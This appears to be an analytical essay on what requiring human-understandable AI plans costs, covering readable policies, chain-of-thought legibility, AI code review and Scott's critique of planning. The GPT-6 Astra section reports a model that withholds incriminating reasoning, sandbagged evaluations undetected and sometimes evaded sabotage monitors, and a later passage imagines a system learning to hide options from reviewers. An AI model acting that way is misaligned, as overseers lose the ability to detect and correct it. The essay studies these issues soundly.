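| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:40 | crashed | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road (new) | 1:51 | crashed | 1:54 (69%) |
| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 (new) | 3:16 | crashed | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:19 | crashed | 2:46 (100%) |

On the training tracks, the readable program took 13 percent longer than the fast network on G-Track-1 and 45 percent longer on Aalborg, so those laps alone would have favored the network. On the new tracks, the network crashed every time, while the program always finished.

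The cautious networks were just as opaque, yet most finished the new tracks too. Driving slowly therefore explains much of the programs' advantage. Rajabpour and colleagues suspect that the programs would also have failed if the training method had found faster programs. But the cautious networks were hard to train. Only 13 of 30 learned to finish laps on G-Track-1 and 4 of 15 on Aalborg, and the table's percentages cover only those.

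### Larger grids, tighter parking spaces

In another set of tasks, an agent had to climb stairs, escape a maze, or place and collect markers, first on a small grid and then on a 100 by 100 grid. Networks that saw the whole grid solved the small stairs and mazes perfectly but scored zero on the large ones. Readable programs scored perfectly on the stairs and mazes at both sizes.

Rajabpour and colleagues then tried a simpler network that could see only the nearby squares and its own last action, much as the programs did. It scored perfectly on four of the five large tasks, including two where the programs scored 0.21 and 0.45. An agent that sees only its surroundings can learn a rule such as "follow the right-hand wall", which works in a maze of any size. The networks that saw everything had more chances to pick up patterns that happened to hold on small grids. On the fifth task, harvesting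 markers, the scores of both the simple network and the programs fell sharply on the large grid.

The results were less favorable to readable programs in the parking task, where a car had to leave a space between two others. When the researchers tightened the space for the test, the programs' average success rate fell from 26 to 16 percent and the networks' from 86 to 18 percent, so the networks still did slightly better. But 2 of the 30 programs solved every test position, which none of the 15 networks did. A buyer who could test many programs and keep the best would therefore prefer a program, though one who had to take a policy at random would slightly prefer a network.

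Rajabpour and colleagues also made a maze with few walls, where an agent needs to remember where it has been. They had a language model write and improve programs for it. After 21 rounds it produced breadth-first search, which explores outwards from the start one layer at a time. This program scored perfectly on both small and large mazes, while networks scored about 0.1 on each. The program came from a single run and assumes that the agent can jump between distant squares, so the comparison may not have been fair. Still, the AI system found an excellent solution that any programmer would recognize.

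Other recent work suggests that readable policies often lose little performance under ordinary conditions. *BASIL* (2025) describes a method that evolves short lists of rules for controlling simulated machines, and reports that in most cases these rules perform as well as neural networks trained by reinforcement learning.

A committee may not be able to understand the programs these researchers call readable, though. One example racing program has one condition and two formulas, but the formulas include constants such as 3.97 and 48.79. A reader could follow every line without knowing why those numbers keep the car on the road. Rajabpour and colleagues say only that the programs tend to be easier to interpret "intuitively". *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) goes further by training simpler policies to imitate networks and scoring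 how easily someone could work through them by hand, but neither of its two measures involves human readers.

### A readable model with a dangerous pattern

In an older study, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Rich Caruana and colleagues predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die, using a model whose parts a doctor could inspect as graphs. It was about as accurate as the opaque methods they compared it with. They saw in the graphs that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk. This was because hospitals had sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the extra care kept more of them alive.

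The pattern was real and helped the model predict deaths in the existing records. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, asthma patients would have lost the care that made them look safe. An opaque model that had learned the same pattern would have failed in the same way, but doctors could see the problem in the readable model and correct it before anyone changed the treatment.

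### Did performance fall, and did brittleness rise?

Requiring understandability usually lowered measured performance in these experiments, sometimes by a lot. The losses were largest when the requirement changed what the system did, as when the search robot took the route its commander expected or the maths model had to solve and explain in one text. They were much smaller when the system could keep its best answer and focus on explaining it. This favours a requirement that lets a plan stay complicated as long as reviewers get the help they need to follow it. However, the best evidence that a system can explain its answer with little loss of performance comes from school mathematics, where a short proof can contain everything a checker needs, and a plan for a region's hospitals may have no equivalent.

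These experiments provide no good evidence that making systems understandable made them more brittle. The readable programs lost less performance than ordinary networks when the tracks, grids and parking spaces changed, and swapping the nationalities did not affect the MONA agent. But speed and limited information explain much of the programs' advantage, and an opaque network can have both, so it would be wrong to conclude that readability itself makes a system robust.

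These tests also don't reproduce the kind of failure that worried Scott. A larger maze still has a right-hand wall, so a simple rule that ignores the maze's size still works. Foresters left the soil out of their plans, and it later turned out to matter. A closer test would give a readable policy and an opaque one the same information, train them to be equally cautious, and then change something the readable policy had left out to stay simple. In the racing simulator, for example, both policies could be trained on a dry road and tested on a wet one, when only the opaque policy had learned to use the sensor that detects a skid.

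## AI systems in use: readable reasoning and the limits of human review

Companies rarely run the same task with both a readable AI system and an opaque one, so watching AI systems in use can't isolate what is lost by requiring readability as cleanly as an experiment can. It does show what people do when understanding a system's work takes time and money. Useful evidence exists on two kinds of output: the chain of thought (the text a language model writes while working towards an answer) and computer code.

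### Why reasoning text can drift from ordinary language

A language model first learns to write from text that people wrote, so its reasoning starts out in ordinary language. Developers then often train it further by having it attempt each problem several times and rewarding only correct final answers, which makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. If a successful attempt contains a stray word, training can make that word more likely along with the useful steps around it, and the word tends to persist unless it leads to wrong answers. A private shorthand that led to more correct answers than English would earn more reward.

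OpenAI's model o3 has used words such as "marinade" and "vantage" strangely in its reasoning. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a research project begun in late 2025, cites this example and tried to produce the same kind of drift in small models that were learning to solve maths problems. When the researchers made the models pick words much more randomly during training, some models scattered bits of code and foreign scripts through their reasoning but kept getting the answers right. The steps they needed were still there in plain English, and they seem to have learned to ignore the rest, so removing the nonsense probably would not have made them less accurate.

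The researchers also rewarded models for keeping to a length limit, hoping they would compress useful reasoning into a form that people couldn't read. Instead, the models mostly reasoned badly. As the researchers gradually tightened the limit, one model's answers shrank to about 180 tokens (words or parts of words) and its accuracy fell from a peak of 80 percent to 47 percent. Another model learned to write almost exactly 50 tokens. Asked how far A beats B in a 200-metre race if A takes 18 seconds and B takes seven seconds longer, it used up its tokens on remarks such as "The speed of A and B are known" and answered 14 metres instead of 56. A committee that limited every plan to one page might do similar damage, even if its members were willing to read ten.

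People disagree about whether models' reasoning normally drifts away from readable English. In *The unintelligibility is ours*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter responds to people who cite Anthropic's models as evidence that it doesn't, arguing that Anthropic's training has clearly pushed their reasoning toward readable English. If so, Anthropic may already be giving something up for legibility during training, where outsiders can't measure the loss. Readable reasoning can also mislead, because training for correct answers may not encourage a model to write down how it really reached them, a researcher says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026).

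### How much illegible reasoning contributes

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose found that many reasoning models wrote passages that were hard to follow and then gave clear answers. To test whether models use these passages, he made a model answer using only the readable portions of its reasoning, and its accuracy fell by 53 percent.

That looks like a large loss for the sake of readability, but deleting a step is different from writing it clearly. If a teacher crosses out every line of a student's working that she can't read, the student may lose the thread, yet he might have done just as well with neater handwriting. In another test, closer to the real choice, Jose generated 100 attempts at each of 100 questions. He found very little overall correlation between an attempt's legibility and its correctness, although many individual questions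 showed a stronger correlation in one direction or the other.

Some of the illegibility also turned out to come from how the model was hosted. Jose had run R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, through a hosting company called Targon. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again with another host, Novita. Both runs used 100 hard science questions, with three attempts at each, and an AI judge scored the reasoning for illegibility. The average score fell from 4.3 with Targon to 2.3 with Novita. A fifth of the attempts with Targon had scored 7 or more, but none scored above 5 with Novita.

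Novita's version of the model was more readable and also more accurate. It got 40.5 percent of answers fully right and 28.8 percent wrong, compared with 36.6 percent and 40.3 percent for Targon's. On the questions where Targon's reasoning was least legible, 78 percent of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48 percent of Novita's. Targon had probably set the model up badly, which made its reasoning harder to read and less accurate.

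Jose replied that he found this convincing and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. He still thinks illegible text could help a model, even if clearer text would help it more. nostalgebraist agrees that this is possible and didn't test it, so the rerun doesn't overturn the deletion result. But that result doesn't show how much performance the model would lose by reasoning legibly from the start, and R1 may have lost none. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* describes similar trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models, and warns about the limits of using AI judges to detect it.

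### Paying for readable reasoning with computation

Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found a different sort of cost, in computation. Their paper, *Monitoring Monitorability*, measured how well an AI monitor could tell from a model's output whether the model had done something of interest, such as cheating on a task. The monitor generally did better when the model reasoned for longer. A developer can often reach the same level of capability with either a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons for longer. The smaller model tends to be easier to monitor but uses more computation overall.

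Suppose, to invent some figures, that the large model costs 10 cents per thousand tokens and solves a problem in one thousand, while the small model costs 4 cents per thousand and needs four thousand. Their answers are equally good, but the small model, which is easier to monitor, costs 16 cents instead of 10 and takes longer. A health ministry planning its medicine supply once a week could probably afford to pay 60 percent more for computation, but a company answering millions of questions a day might not want to.

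A monitor can spot cheating without understanding the plan. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) proposed a measure that comes closer to testing understanding. It scores legibility (whether a person could follow the reasoning) separately from coverage (whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several leading models scored well in October 2025, but an AI judge gave the scores, and the test doesn't cover models that are trying to hide something.

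### GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the model was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught, and it could sometimes get past OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra was hiding messages inside innocent-looking text.

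A longer chain of thought doesn't seem to make Astra as easy to monitor as Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's model card as reporting significantly lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths", so Astra would usually be harder to monitor even if a developer made it write as much as Sol.

Astra is more capable than Sol and harder to monitor. OpenAI also changed much else between the two models, including the training data and the way it graded answers, so the difference doesn't show that it gave up monitorability for capability. To test for that tradeoff, someone would still need to train a version of Astra to stay as monitorable as Sol and measure what it could no longer do.

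A change in model design could make the trade-off between readable reasoning and efficiency more direct. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, in which a model can pass its intermediate results through the same layers several times before writing the next word. Such a model can do more of its work without writing anything down. The safety experts quoted there worried that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read any of the steps, but they didn't claim that it had necessarily made Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) had already warned that models which reason in numbers rather than words limit what people can see, even if nobody trains them to hide anything. If such designs are much more efficient, a company that keeps its model's reasoning in words will give up more efficiency than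 it does now.

OpenAI also pays to have Astra's reasoning read. It now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost", though it gives no figure. It would have to pay for this supervision even if keeping Astra's reasoning readable had no drawbacks.

OpenAI's own tests can't establish how safe Astra is. OpenAI reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. If those flags relied partly on the chain of thought, some of the drop could be because Astra's chain of thought revealed less. OpenAI's admission that monitorability fell is easier to believe, because the company had little to gain by making it.

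### Twice the code, and not enough reviewers

Even perfectly readable work does not help a reviewer who has no time to read it. Programmers usually submit each change for review as a pull request before merging it into the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year by using AI.

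The company reached that point in ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. AI may not account for the whole increase. The researchers' preferred estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is a gain of 1.46 times, and some of their other methods give smaller estimates.

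Reviewers couldn't keep up as the company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Human reviewers left written comments on about 39 percent of pull requests before the target and about 21 percent by the end.

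These figures allow a rough estimate of how much a comprehensibility requirement would have reduced the number of pull requests the company handled. Before the target, reviewers commented on 39 of every 100 pull requests. By the end, there were 310 for every original 100, and reviewers commented on about 65 of them. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests and reviewers could not have commented on any more than they did, it would have handled about 167 (65 divided by 0.39) instead of 310. If it had required a written comment on every one, it would have handled 65, fewer than before it set the target. Reviewers might have worked faster under either requirement, and someone who approves a change without comment may have understood it completely. Still, the requirement could easily have eliminated most of the increase.

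All of that would have taken time. The company reviewed less, but He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91 to 85 percent. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

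This is decent evidence that the code didn't suddenly get worse, but weak evidence about slower damage. Counting reverts and quick fixes misses outages, unnoticed faults, and code that will be hard to change later because nobody understands it. The company may also have given AI the safer changes. The researchers worked independently of the company, which only supplied the data, but others can't check the result because the company is anonymous and its data are private. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, and the gain was small and statistically uncertain in older repositories.

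Nobody measured what the developers or reviewers understood. About four in five pull requests have no written sign that a second person thought about the change. The programmer who submitted the change may have understood every line, or may only have seen that the tests passed.

The pattern in open-source projects is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in 2,135 repositories of AI software, people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such traces. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among "fleet operators", presumably people running many AI agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 percent. Their rate was only about 50 percent in early 2024, before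 such agents were in use, so some of them were already avoiding review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI were closed without explicit review, and that contributors who didn't own the code got approval faster than core members.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Bun is a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's model Claude to translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, which catches many memory errors automatically. According to *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), the original had 535,496 lines without comments, and the translation took 11 days. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were working at once. The computation would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about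 a year.

Two more copies of Claude reviewed every line. They saw the change but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and were told to look for ways it could be wrong. Sumner checked that these reviewers were catching real discrepancies and read a lot of the code himself, but not all of it. The finished change added just over a million lines. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read them once, which is more than a year of full-time work. At $100 an hour, that would cost about $250,000, more than Claude's work did.

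Sumner understood the plan. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, read the resulting guide, and tried it on three files before starting on all 1,448. He also had Claude keep the old structure so that anyone who knew the Zig code could find their way around the Rust. The plan was legible enough for a committee to approve, even though it led to a million lines of code that no person had read in full.

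Keeping the structure familiar probably meant making less use of Rust's safety checks than a fresh design could have. About 4 percent of the translated code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of those checks. Sumner expects to reduce that share gradually, but some of it is unavoidable because Bun also uses libraries in other languages. Apart from readability, he had good reason to copy the old design because a straightforward translation was less risky.

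Sumner relied mainly on tests for confidence that the new code worked. Bun's test suite makes more than a million checks, and because it is written in a third language, the same tests could run on both versions. He merged the new version only after it passed all the tests on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

Sumner lists 19 known regressions that the tests missed, where something that had worked before stopped working. All have since been fixed. Most came from lines that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a line both checked a result and did the work that produced it. In Zig the work always happened, but Rust drops that kind of check from the version it builds for users, so the work was skipped too. A person comparing the two versions side by side could easily have approved that line. In another case, Claude left in a temporary value that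 cut how many long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000.

On balance, the quality seems to have improved. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs, and that a test that repeatedly packages a project now uses about 600 megabytes of memory, down from up to 6,700. The case suggests that people can sometimes manage without understanding every line if they understand the structure and have very good tests. But few plans come with a million ready-made checks. A ministry, for example, can't try out next winter's medicine deliveries overnight to see which clinics would run out.

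Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so his account is also a company's report on its own product. The programmer Simon Willison examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found a version number for Bun that was newer than any public release (Willison 2026). This is outside evidence that Anthropic was using the new version, but not that the code is good. Sumner compares the translation with a year of hand translation that nobody carried out, and a company whose translation had failed would have had less reason to publish the details. The 19 regressions are only the ones people had noticed in the eight weeks after he merged the code.

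## Does the critique of state planning apply to AI plans?

People who worry about readable AI plans have no ready-made test like Sumner's, so they tend to argue from history. They fear that AI systems will simplify plans for committees as states simplified societies for officials, with equally bad results. *Seeing Like a System* (2026), a working paper by an independent scholar, makes nearly this claim. It argues that demands for auditability and predictability systematically favour simplified models over intelligence that responds to its context.

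This argument works only if the causes of Scott's failures are also present when a committee reviews a plan. Some of them probably are.

### Few variables and the power to say no

People in ministries and review committees can attend to only a few things at once. Scott argues that planners got precise answers by asking narrow questions. A forester can calculate the volume of saleable wood much more exactly than he can judge the quality of the soil. High-modernist planners treated each place as if it had only one function, which in a planned hospital was to provide professional care quickly. But a hospital is also where relatives wait for news and junior nurses learn from older ones. A committee with an afternoon to review an AI's plan for forty hospitals will probably also ask about only a few things.

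Reviewers can simplify plans just by choosing which ones to approve. In 1868 the German forester in charge of colonial India's forests proposed community forests alongside the state's timber forests, and British administrators vetoed the community forests. Some German foresters also advocated mixed woodland, but Scott concludes that officials tended to choose whatever best suited legibility, management and revenue. The veto may be the closest thing in his book to a comprehensibility requirement, since the administrators were reviewing a proposal from someone who knew more about forests than they did. But they may have understood the proposal and rejected the community forests because they didn't want villagers to have the wood.

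Training could make an AI system anticipate such choices. Suppose its reward is the plan's value if the committee approves it and zero otherwise. A plain plan is worth 100 and has a 95 percent chance of approval, so it earns 95 on average. Adding a special rule for clinics near the border would raise the value to 103 but make the plan harder to follow, lowering the chance of approval to 90 percent. That plan earns only 92.7 on average, so the system learns to leave the rule out. The rule would have to raise the plan's value to almost 106 to be worth including. If the reward depends on approval alone, the system will leave the rule out however valuable it is, and the committee will never know that it was an option.

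Human organisations often survive bad plans because people quietly depart from them. Scott describes a study of two East German factories that had old machines, poor materials and strict quotas. Each depended on two fairly junior employees. One improvised repairs and disguised flaws in the products. The other drove around the country bartering soap powder, cosmetics and good wine for spare parts. The official plan included neither job. Scott thinks all formal systems depend on such informal work.

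An AI system that may carry out only what its reviewers have approved can't make such trips. Raghavan and Schneier (2024), in *Seeing Like a Data Structure*, point out that workers can bring a company almost to a halt just by following its rules exactly. A strictly obedient AI system would always follow the rules exactly, so a simple plan might break down more easily when the system carries it out than when people do. Nurses and drivers could still improvise, as long as the system hadn't replaced them.

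### A hospital network that fits on one page

Suppose an AI system buys medicines for forty hospitals, and a committee rejects any plan it can't follow. The hospitals use 1,200 medicines from 70 suppliers, and the system can't explain how it chooses between them. Over two years it moves every hospital to 400 standard medicines from six large suppliers and closes the small pharmacies that used to make up unusual doses. The plan now fits on one page and seems to work better, because the system's forecasts are more accurate and shortages fall from 5 percent of orders to 2 percent.

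Then one supplier goes bankrupt. If each medicine comes from a single supplier and every supplier provides the same number of medicines, the hospitals lose about 67 medicines, or 17 percent of the total. Previously, they would have lost about 17, or 1.4 percent. The pharmacists who could have prepared substitutes have also left. Comparing the plan with its results wouldn't have revealed the danger, because the system had made the plan accurate by changing the hospitals.

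Scott compares this process to the problem in physics that observing something disturbs it, except that here the disturbance gradually makes the thing look more like the observer's simplified picture. He adds that heavily planned surroundings leave people less skilled and less willing to take the initiative, until they need the supervision that planners assumed they needed. In the same way, the pharmacists who remained in the network might well forget how to find a supplier.

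People also change things to suit software without being told to. Raghavan and Schneier mention businesses that call themselves "Thai Food Near Me" so mapping apps will find them, and songwriters who put the chorus near the beginning because of Spotify's algorithms. Neither example depends on anyone understanding the software. A purchasing system that nobody could read might also cut the suppliers from 70 to six, because bulk orders are cheap and uniform hospitals are easy to predict. A comprehensibility requirement would add another reason to simplify the hospitals, but it would also give the committee a chance to ask why the other 64 suppliers were dropped.

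### Readable plans for an unreadable society

Tanzania's villagization plan was easy to understand. Nyerere explained it in speeches, and a family being trucked to a new village knew roughly what the government intended. But the government couldn't understand the countryside. Requiring AI plans to be comprehensible to humans applies to the plans and leaves society as complicated as it was.

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026), an article on American law, uses "scrutability" for how well the world can understand its regulators, and describes it as something like the inverse of Scott's legibility. A readable AI plan would then be more like a government's published reasons for a decision than a land register.

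This objection seems largely right about Scott's cases. His planners ignored detail mainly because they couldn't see it or thought it unimportant. An AI system could use a soil survey of the whole country and still explain how with a rule anyone can follow, such as "no village on land too dry for crops". But the objection doesn't cover the hospital network, where the demand for a readable plan became a demand for simpler hospitals. The objection is most convincing when the system writing the plan has no power to change what it is planning for. Villagization should also worry supporters of the requirement, because many people understood that plan and it was still a bad one.

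### Tested knowledge and untested plans

Farmers' practices had survived droughts, pests and bad landlords before any official saw them. If a practice has fed a village for two hundred years, that is good evidence that it works, even if nobody can explain it. A new AI plan that nobody can explain has no such record. Officials who swept away metis lost something that worked, while a committee that rejects a new opaque plan loses something that might have worked. The difference matters because even a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw can make an opaque plan not worth adopting, as in the earlier example.

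An AI system could build up its own track record. If it had produced 59 independent plans and none had a serious flaw, a statistician could rule out a flaw rate of 5 percent or more with 95 percent confidence, since 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 0.05. But the plans would have to be old enough for their flaws to show. An inspector who visited 5,900 pure spruce plantations in their sixtieth year would have found no serious flaw, because the flaws appeared later.

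The contrast is also weaker if the opaque plan has absorbed local knowledge. A system that has read ten years of a pharmacist's orders may have picked up her habit of buying more rehydration salts before the rains, though she never thought of it as a rule. Farrell (2024), in *High Modernism made our world*, observes that a language model simplifies the text it learns from but is nothing like a rule. He concludes that it is neither metis nor techne, Scott's word for technical knowledge that people can write down as exact rules. Farrell leaves open whether such models will ease the problems Scott describes or make them worse. If an opaque plan contains some of the pharmacist's metis, a committee that insists on explicit rules could destroy tested knowledge.

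### Who holds the veto

The villagers Scott describes could run away or drag their feet, but they couldn't refuse a plan. Requiring AI plans to be comprehensible lets somebody refuse them, which is a large difference if *high modernism and expert knowledge* is right to call Scott's argument anti-authoritarian rather than anti-scientific. Scott himself writes that some accommodation was inevitable wherever representative institutions worked. A committee's power to reject plans might lead to a dull hospital plan, but it is hard to see how it could lead to anything like collectivization.

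The protection the veto gives depends on who holds it. In India, British administrators held one and used it against the villagers' forests. A committee in the capital may likewise reject a plan because it is hard to follow, even though the patients it affects would have welcomed it. Requiring comprehensible plans gives those patients no say unless someone deliberately includes them.

Reviewers may also fail to use their veto. Caputo quotes the Supreme Court justice John Paul Stevens, who admitted during deliberations over a technical pollution case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A strict comprehensibility requirement would oblige a confused reviewer to reject the plan, but a tired committee might soon start approving plans it doesn't understand. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that AI systems can in effect make decisions even where people formally keep the final say,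 because the systems structure people's choices. If an AI system offers five plans and all of them close the same clinic, the committee can't keep the clinic open by choosing among them.

### When the AI system is the distant planner

The AI system may have more in common with the crude official than with the villager whose subtle knowledge the official ignores, although people who worry about the requirement usually compare it to the villager. A system that runs forty hospitals from a data centre has no direct contact with patients and relies on records for its information about the roads. If it has to publish a readable plan, a nurse who sees that her deliveries will come by the valley road can point out that the road floods.

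In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade call the use of machine learning to organise social, economic and political life "high-tech modernism". They use the history of American credit to show what people lose when they can't understand a planner's decisions. Until the 1970s, lenders routinely judged applicants by sex, race, marital status or neighbourhood. Redlining, the practice of refusing loans to poor and mostly Black districts, was unjust, but anyone could see it on a map. After the law banned such discrimination, lenders increasingly relied on individual credit scores, which people found harder to challenge together. Some lenders now use machine learning to find much weaker signals, such as the average battery level of an applicant's phone. People refused a loan partly because of such a signal are unlikely to find others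 in the same position.

This seems to be the strongest reason to think that Scott's critique supports the requirement, but only if the people affected can read the plan. A plan that suits the committee may not meet their needs. The nurse needs the line about her own clinic, which a one-page summary for the committee would probably leave out. She also needs some way to make the system change its plan, since Tanzanian farmers often knew what was wrong with the site of a new village and that knowledge did little to help them.

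### Can AI take in the detail that officials left out?

States simplified partly because reading detailed records took so much work. *Computational foundations of the human world* (2026) distinguishes where information is from where it is processed. Information is nearly always scattered, as Hayek argued, but it can be processed in one office, in thousands of places, or in some mixture of the two. Officials who wanted to process it in one office had to condense it first. A machine that reads every clinic's notes overnight has much less need to condense them.

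In *Meaning Is Not A Metric*, Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues (2025) argue that language models could make context legible on a large scale. They distinguish thin descriptions, usually numbers that fit everyone into the same form, from thick descriptions, usually words that keep the circumstances. Hospitals judge themselves by thin measures such as length of stay and readmission rates. A thin record might show that a patient went home after three days. A nurse might note that he went early because his daughter can change the dressing, though he lives up two flights of stairs. Until recently only people could read and weigh such notes, so no health system could use millions of them at once.

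Kommers and colleagues offer this as a research direction and list five unsolved problems, including how to keep several interpretations of the same thing and how to allow for changing meanings. Farrell and Fourcade agree that machine learning strips away much less information than the old bureaucracies did. Netflix sorts viewers into more than two thousand groups, and its categories can shift as people watch. Janeway (2023), in *High-Tech Modernism*, replied that their account should also allow for the limits of machine learning. Some simplification will certainly remain. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *ai as social technology* treats AI models, markets and bureaucracies as different ways of reducing a complicated reality to manageable abstractions.

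A lot of local knowledge also never reaches the machine. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports that people predict their own film ratings better than recommender systems do, and notes that a friend's enthusiasm for a film reaches the platform only if someone reports it. It also cites research showing that asking people for the particular information an algorithm lacks can be more useful than asking for a complete forecast. A hospital system might therefore do better to ask a pharmacist what will be unusual about next month than to ask how many boxes she wants, provided she is willing to answer. *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing know-how within companies, warns that a central store of employees' knowledge may make people less willing to contribute, because writing things down takes effort and they may not trust whoever runs the store.

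If AI solved all this, planners would have less need to simplify societies, but they would still have to simplify plans so that people could understand them. A committee would not read any faster because the system had read a million nurses' notes. The more local detail a system uses, the harder its plan will be to explain, so simplifying plans for human readers could lose more information as systems get better at understanding society.

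Caputo proposes that reviewers use AI too. He describes a "capability-accountability trap", in which governments need expertise to handle new technology but the expertise makes them hard to oversee. AI could translate technical material, identify the assumptions behind a conclusion and let courts question a huge record with little effort, so agencies wouldn't have to become simpler. He would also have judges defer to agencies that had properly audited their AI tools. This might well let an agency keep a complicated plan, but a judge could know that the tools had been audited without understanding the plan. A judge who relies on an AI translation also sees a simplified account, which may leave out an important assumption.

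### Explaining a plan in layers

A committee could accept a complicated plan if it came with explanations at several levels of detail. The first level might be one page on the aims, the budget and the main risks, the second ten pages on each region, and the third a line or two on each decision. The experiments on mathematics problems suggest that a system can keep its best answer and explain it afterwards with little loss, at least where answers are easy to check.

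However, few people will read the bottom level. Suppose a plan contains 5,000 decisions and ten of them are bad. A committee that checks 100 at random has only an 18 percent chance of seeing at least one bad decision. For a 90 percent chance, it would have to check more than 1,000, and it would still have to recognise the bad decision.

Letting each clinic read its own lines of the plan would help more, because somebody who knew the place would then read every decision. But nobody in a clinic would notice a problem that was spread across the whole plan. For example, fifty clinics might each find the location of their reserve stock reasonable without knowing that all fifty reserves were in the same warehouse.

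### Checking the parts and missing the whole

Reviewers could instead split a plan into parts and have different people understand different parts, which is roughly how people understand chemistry or a large aeroplane. A pharmacist would check the stock levels, an engineer the refrigeration and a haulier the routes.

A plan with twenty parts has 190 pairs of parts and 1,140 groups of three, and some of those may interact. One part might cut emergency stocks because another guarantees next-day delivery. A third might move the depot across the river, where rents are lower. Each decision makes sense to the person who checks it, but together they leave the hospitals without medicine when the bridge closes. Scott writes that the planners of the great schemes could guess the immediate consequences of their moves, but nobody could calculate the interaction effects.

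Engineers control interactions by specifying what each part must provide to the others. The delivery part might be required to get medicine there within 24 hours even if any one road closes, and reviewers could then check that the depot's new site still met that requirement. The AI would have to consider only plans whose parts affect each other solely through such requirements. That loses little if the best plan already has this structure, but a lot if the gains come from coordinating everything closely.

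Caputo's history of American agencies shows how courts and Congress kept adding duties to keep records, give reasons and disclose evidence. These duties made individual decisions easier to check, but the system that grew out of them became harder to understand and use. A recent revision of the limit on fine particles in the air changed only one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page explanation. A committee reviewing AI plans could end up with a similar system if it asks for another explanation after every mistake.

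### Local discretion inside a readable frame

The committee could also approve a simple framework and let people closer to the work decide the rest. It might set the budget, a minimum reserve and a rule against running down a neighbour's stock, while each pharmacist chose what to order. The grid in Ohio worked a little like this, since it fixed each farm's boundaries and left the farming to the owner. Scott's favourite modern example is the Vietnam memorial in Washington, a plain wall of soldiers' names in the order they died, which visitors complete with rubbings, poems and objects.

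Some writers on AI governance want to distribute decisions in the same way. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses Scott to argue that many centres with their own decision rights can succeed where a single planning centre can't. Most organisations mix central and local control, according to *Computational foundations of the human world*.

Local discretion can do harm too. The tenant Anoup lived under a landlord whom the emperor could barely supervise, and an unsupervised pharmacist can sell the morphine. Sensible local decisions can also add up to a bad result. If 200 pharmacists each order a little extra because they fear a shortage, their combined orders will cause one.

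It also matters whether people or AI systems have the discretion. If each of 200 pharmacists has a 5 percent chance of making a serious mistake in a given month, about ten clinics will usually be in trouble, and the others can lend them stock. If 200 copies of one AI model decide instead, they may all make the same mistake at once. The average number of mistakes could be the same, but in a month when every copy made one, no clinic would have stock to lend. The committee would know nothing about the decisions that failed, even though it understood the frame.

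### Scott's rules for planners

Scott ends *Seeing Like a State* with four rules of thumb for making development plans less prone to disaster. Planners should take small steps, prefer changes they can undo, allow for surprises, and assume that people who join later will know how to improve the design. He says reforming development practice wasn't his main purpose, and Farrell, who admires the book, finds its answers less compelling than its criticism. Still, the rules suit AI plans well, because the first three offer some protection against a plan that nobody understands.

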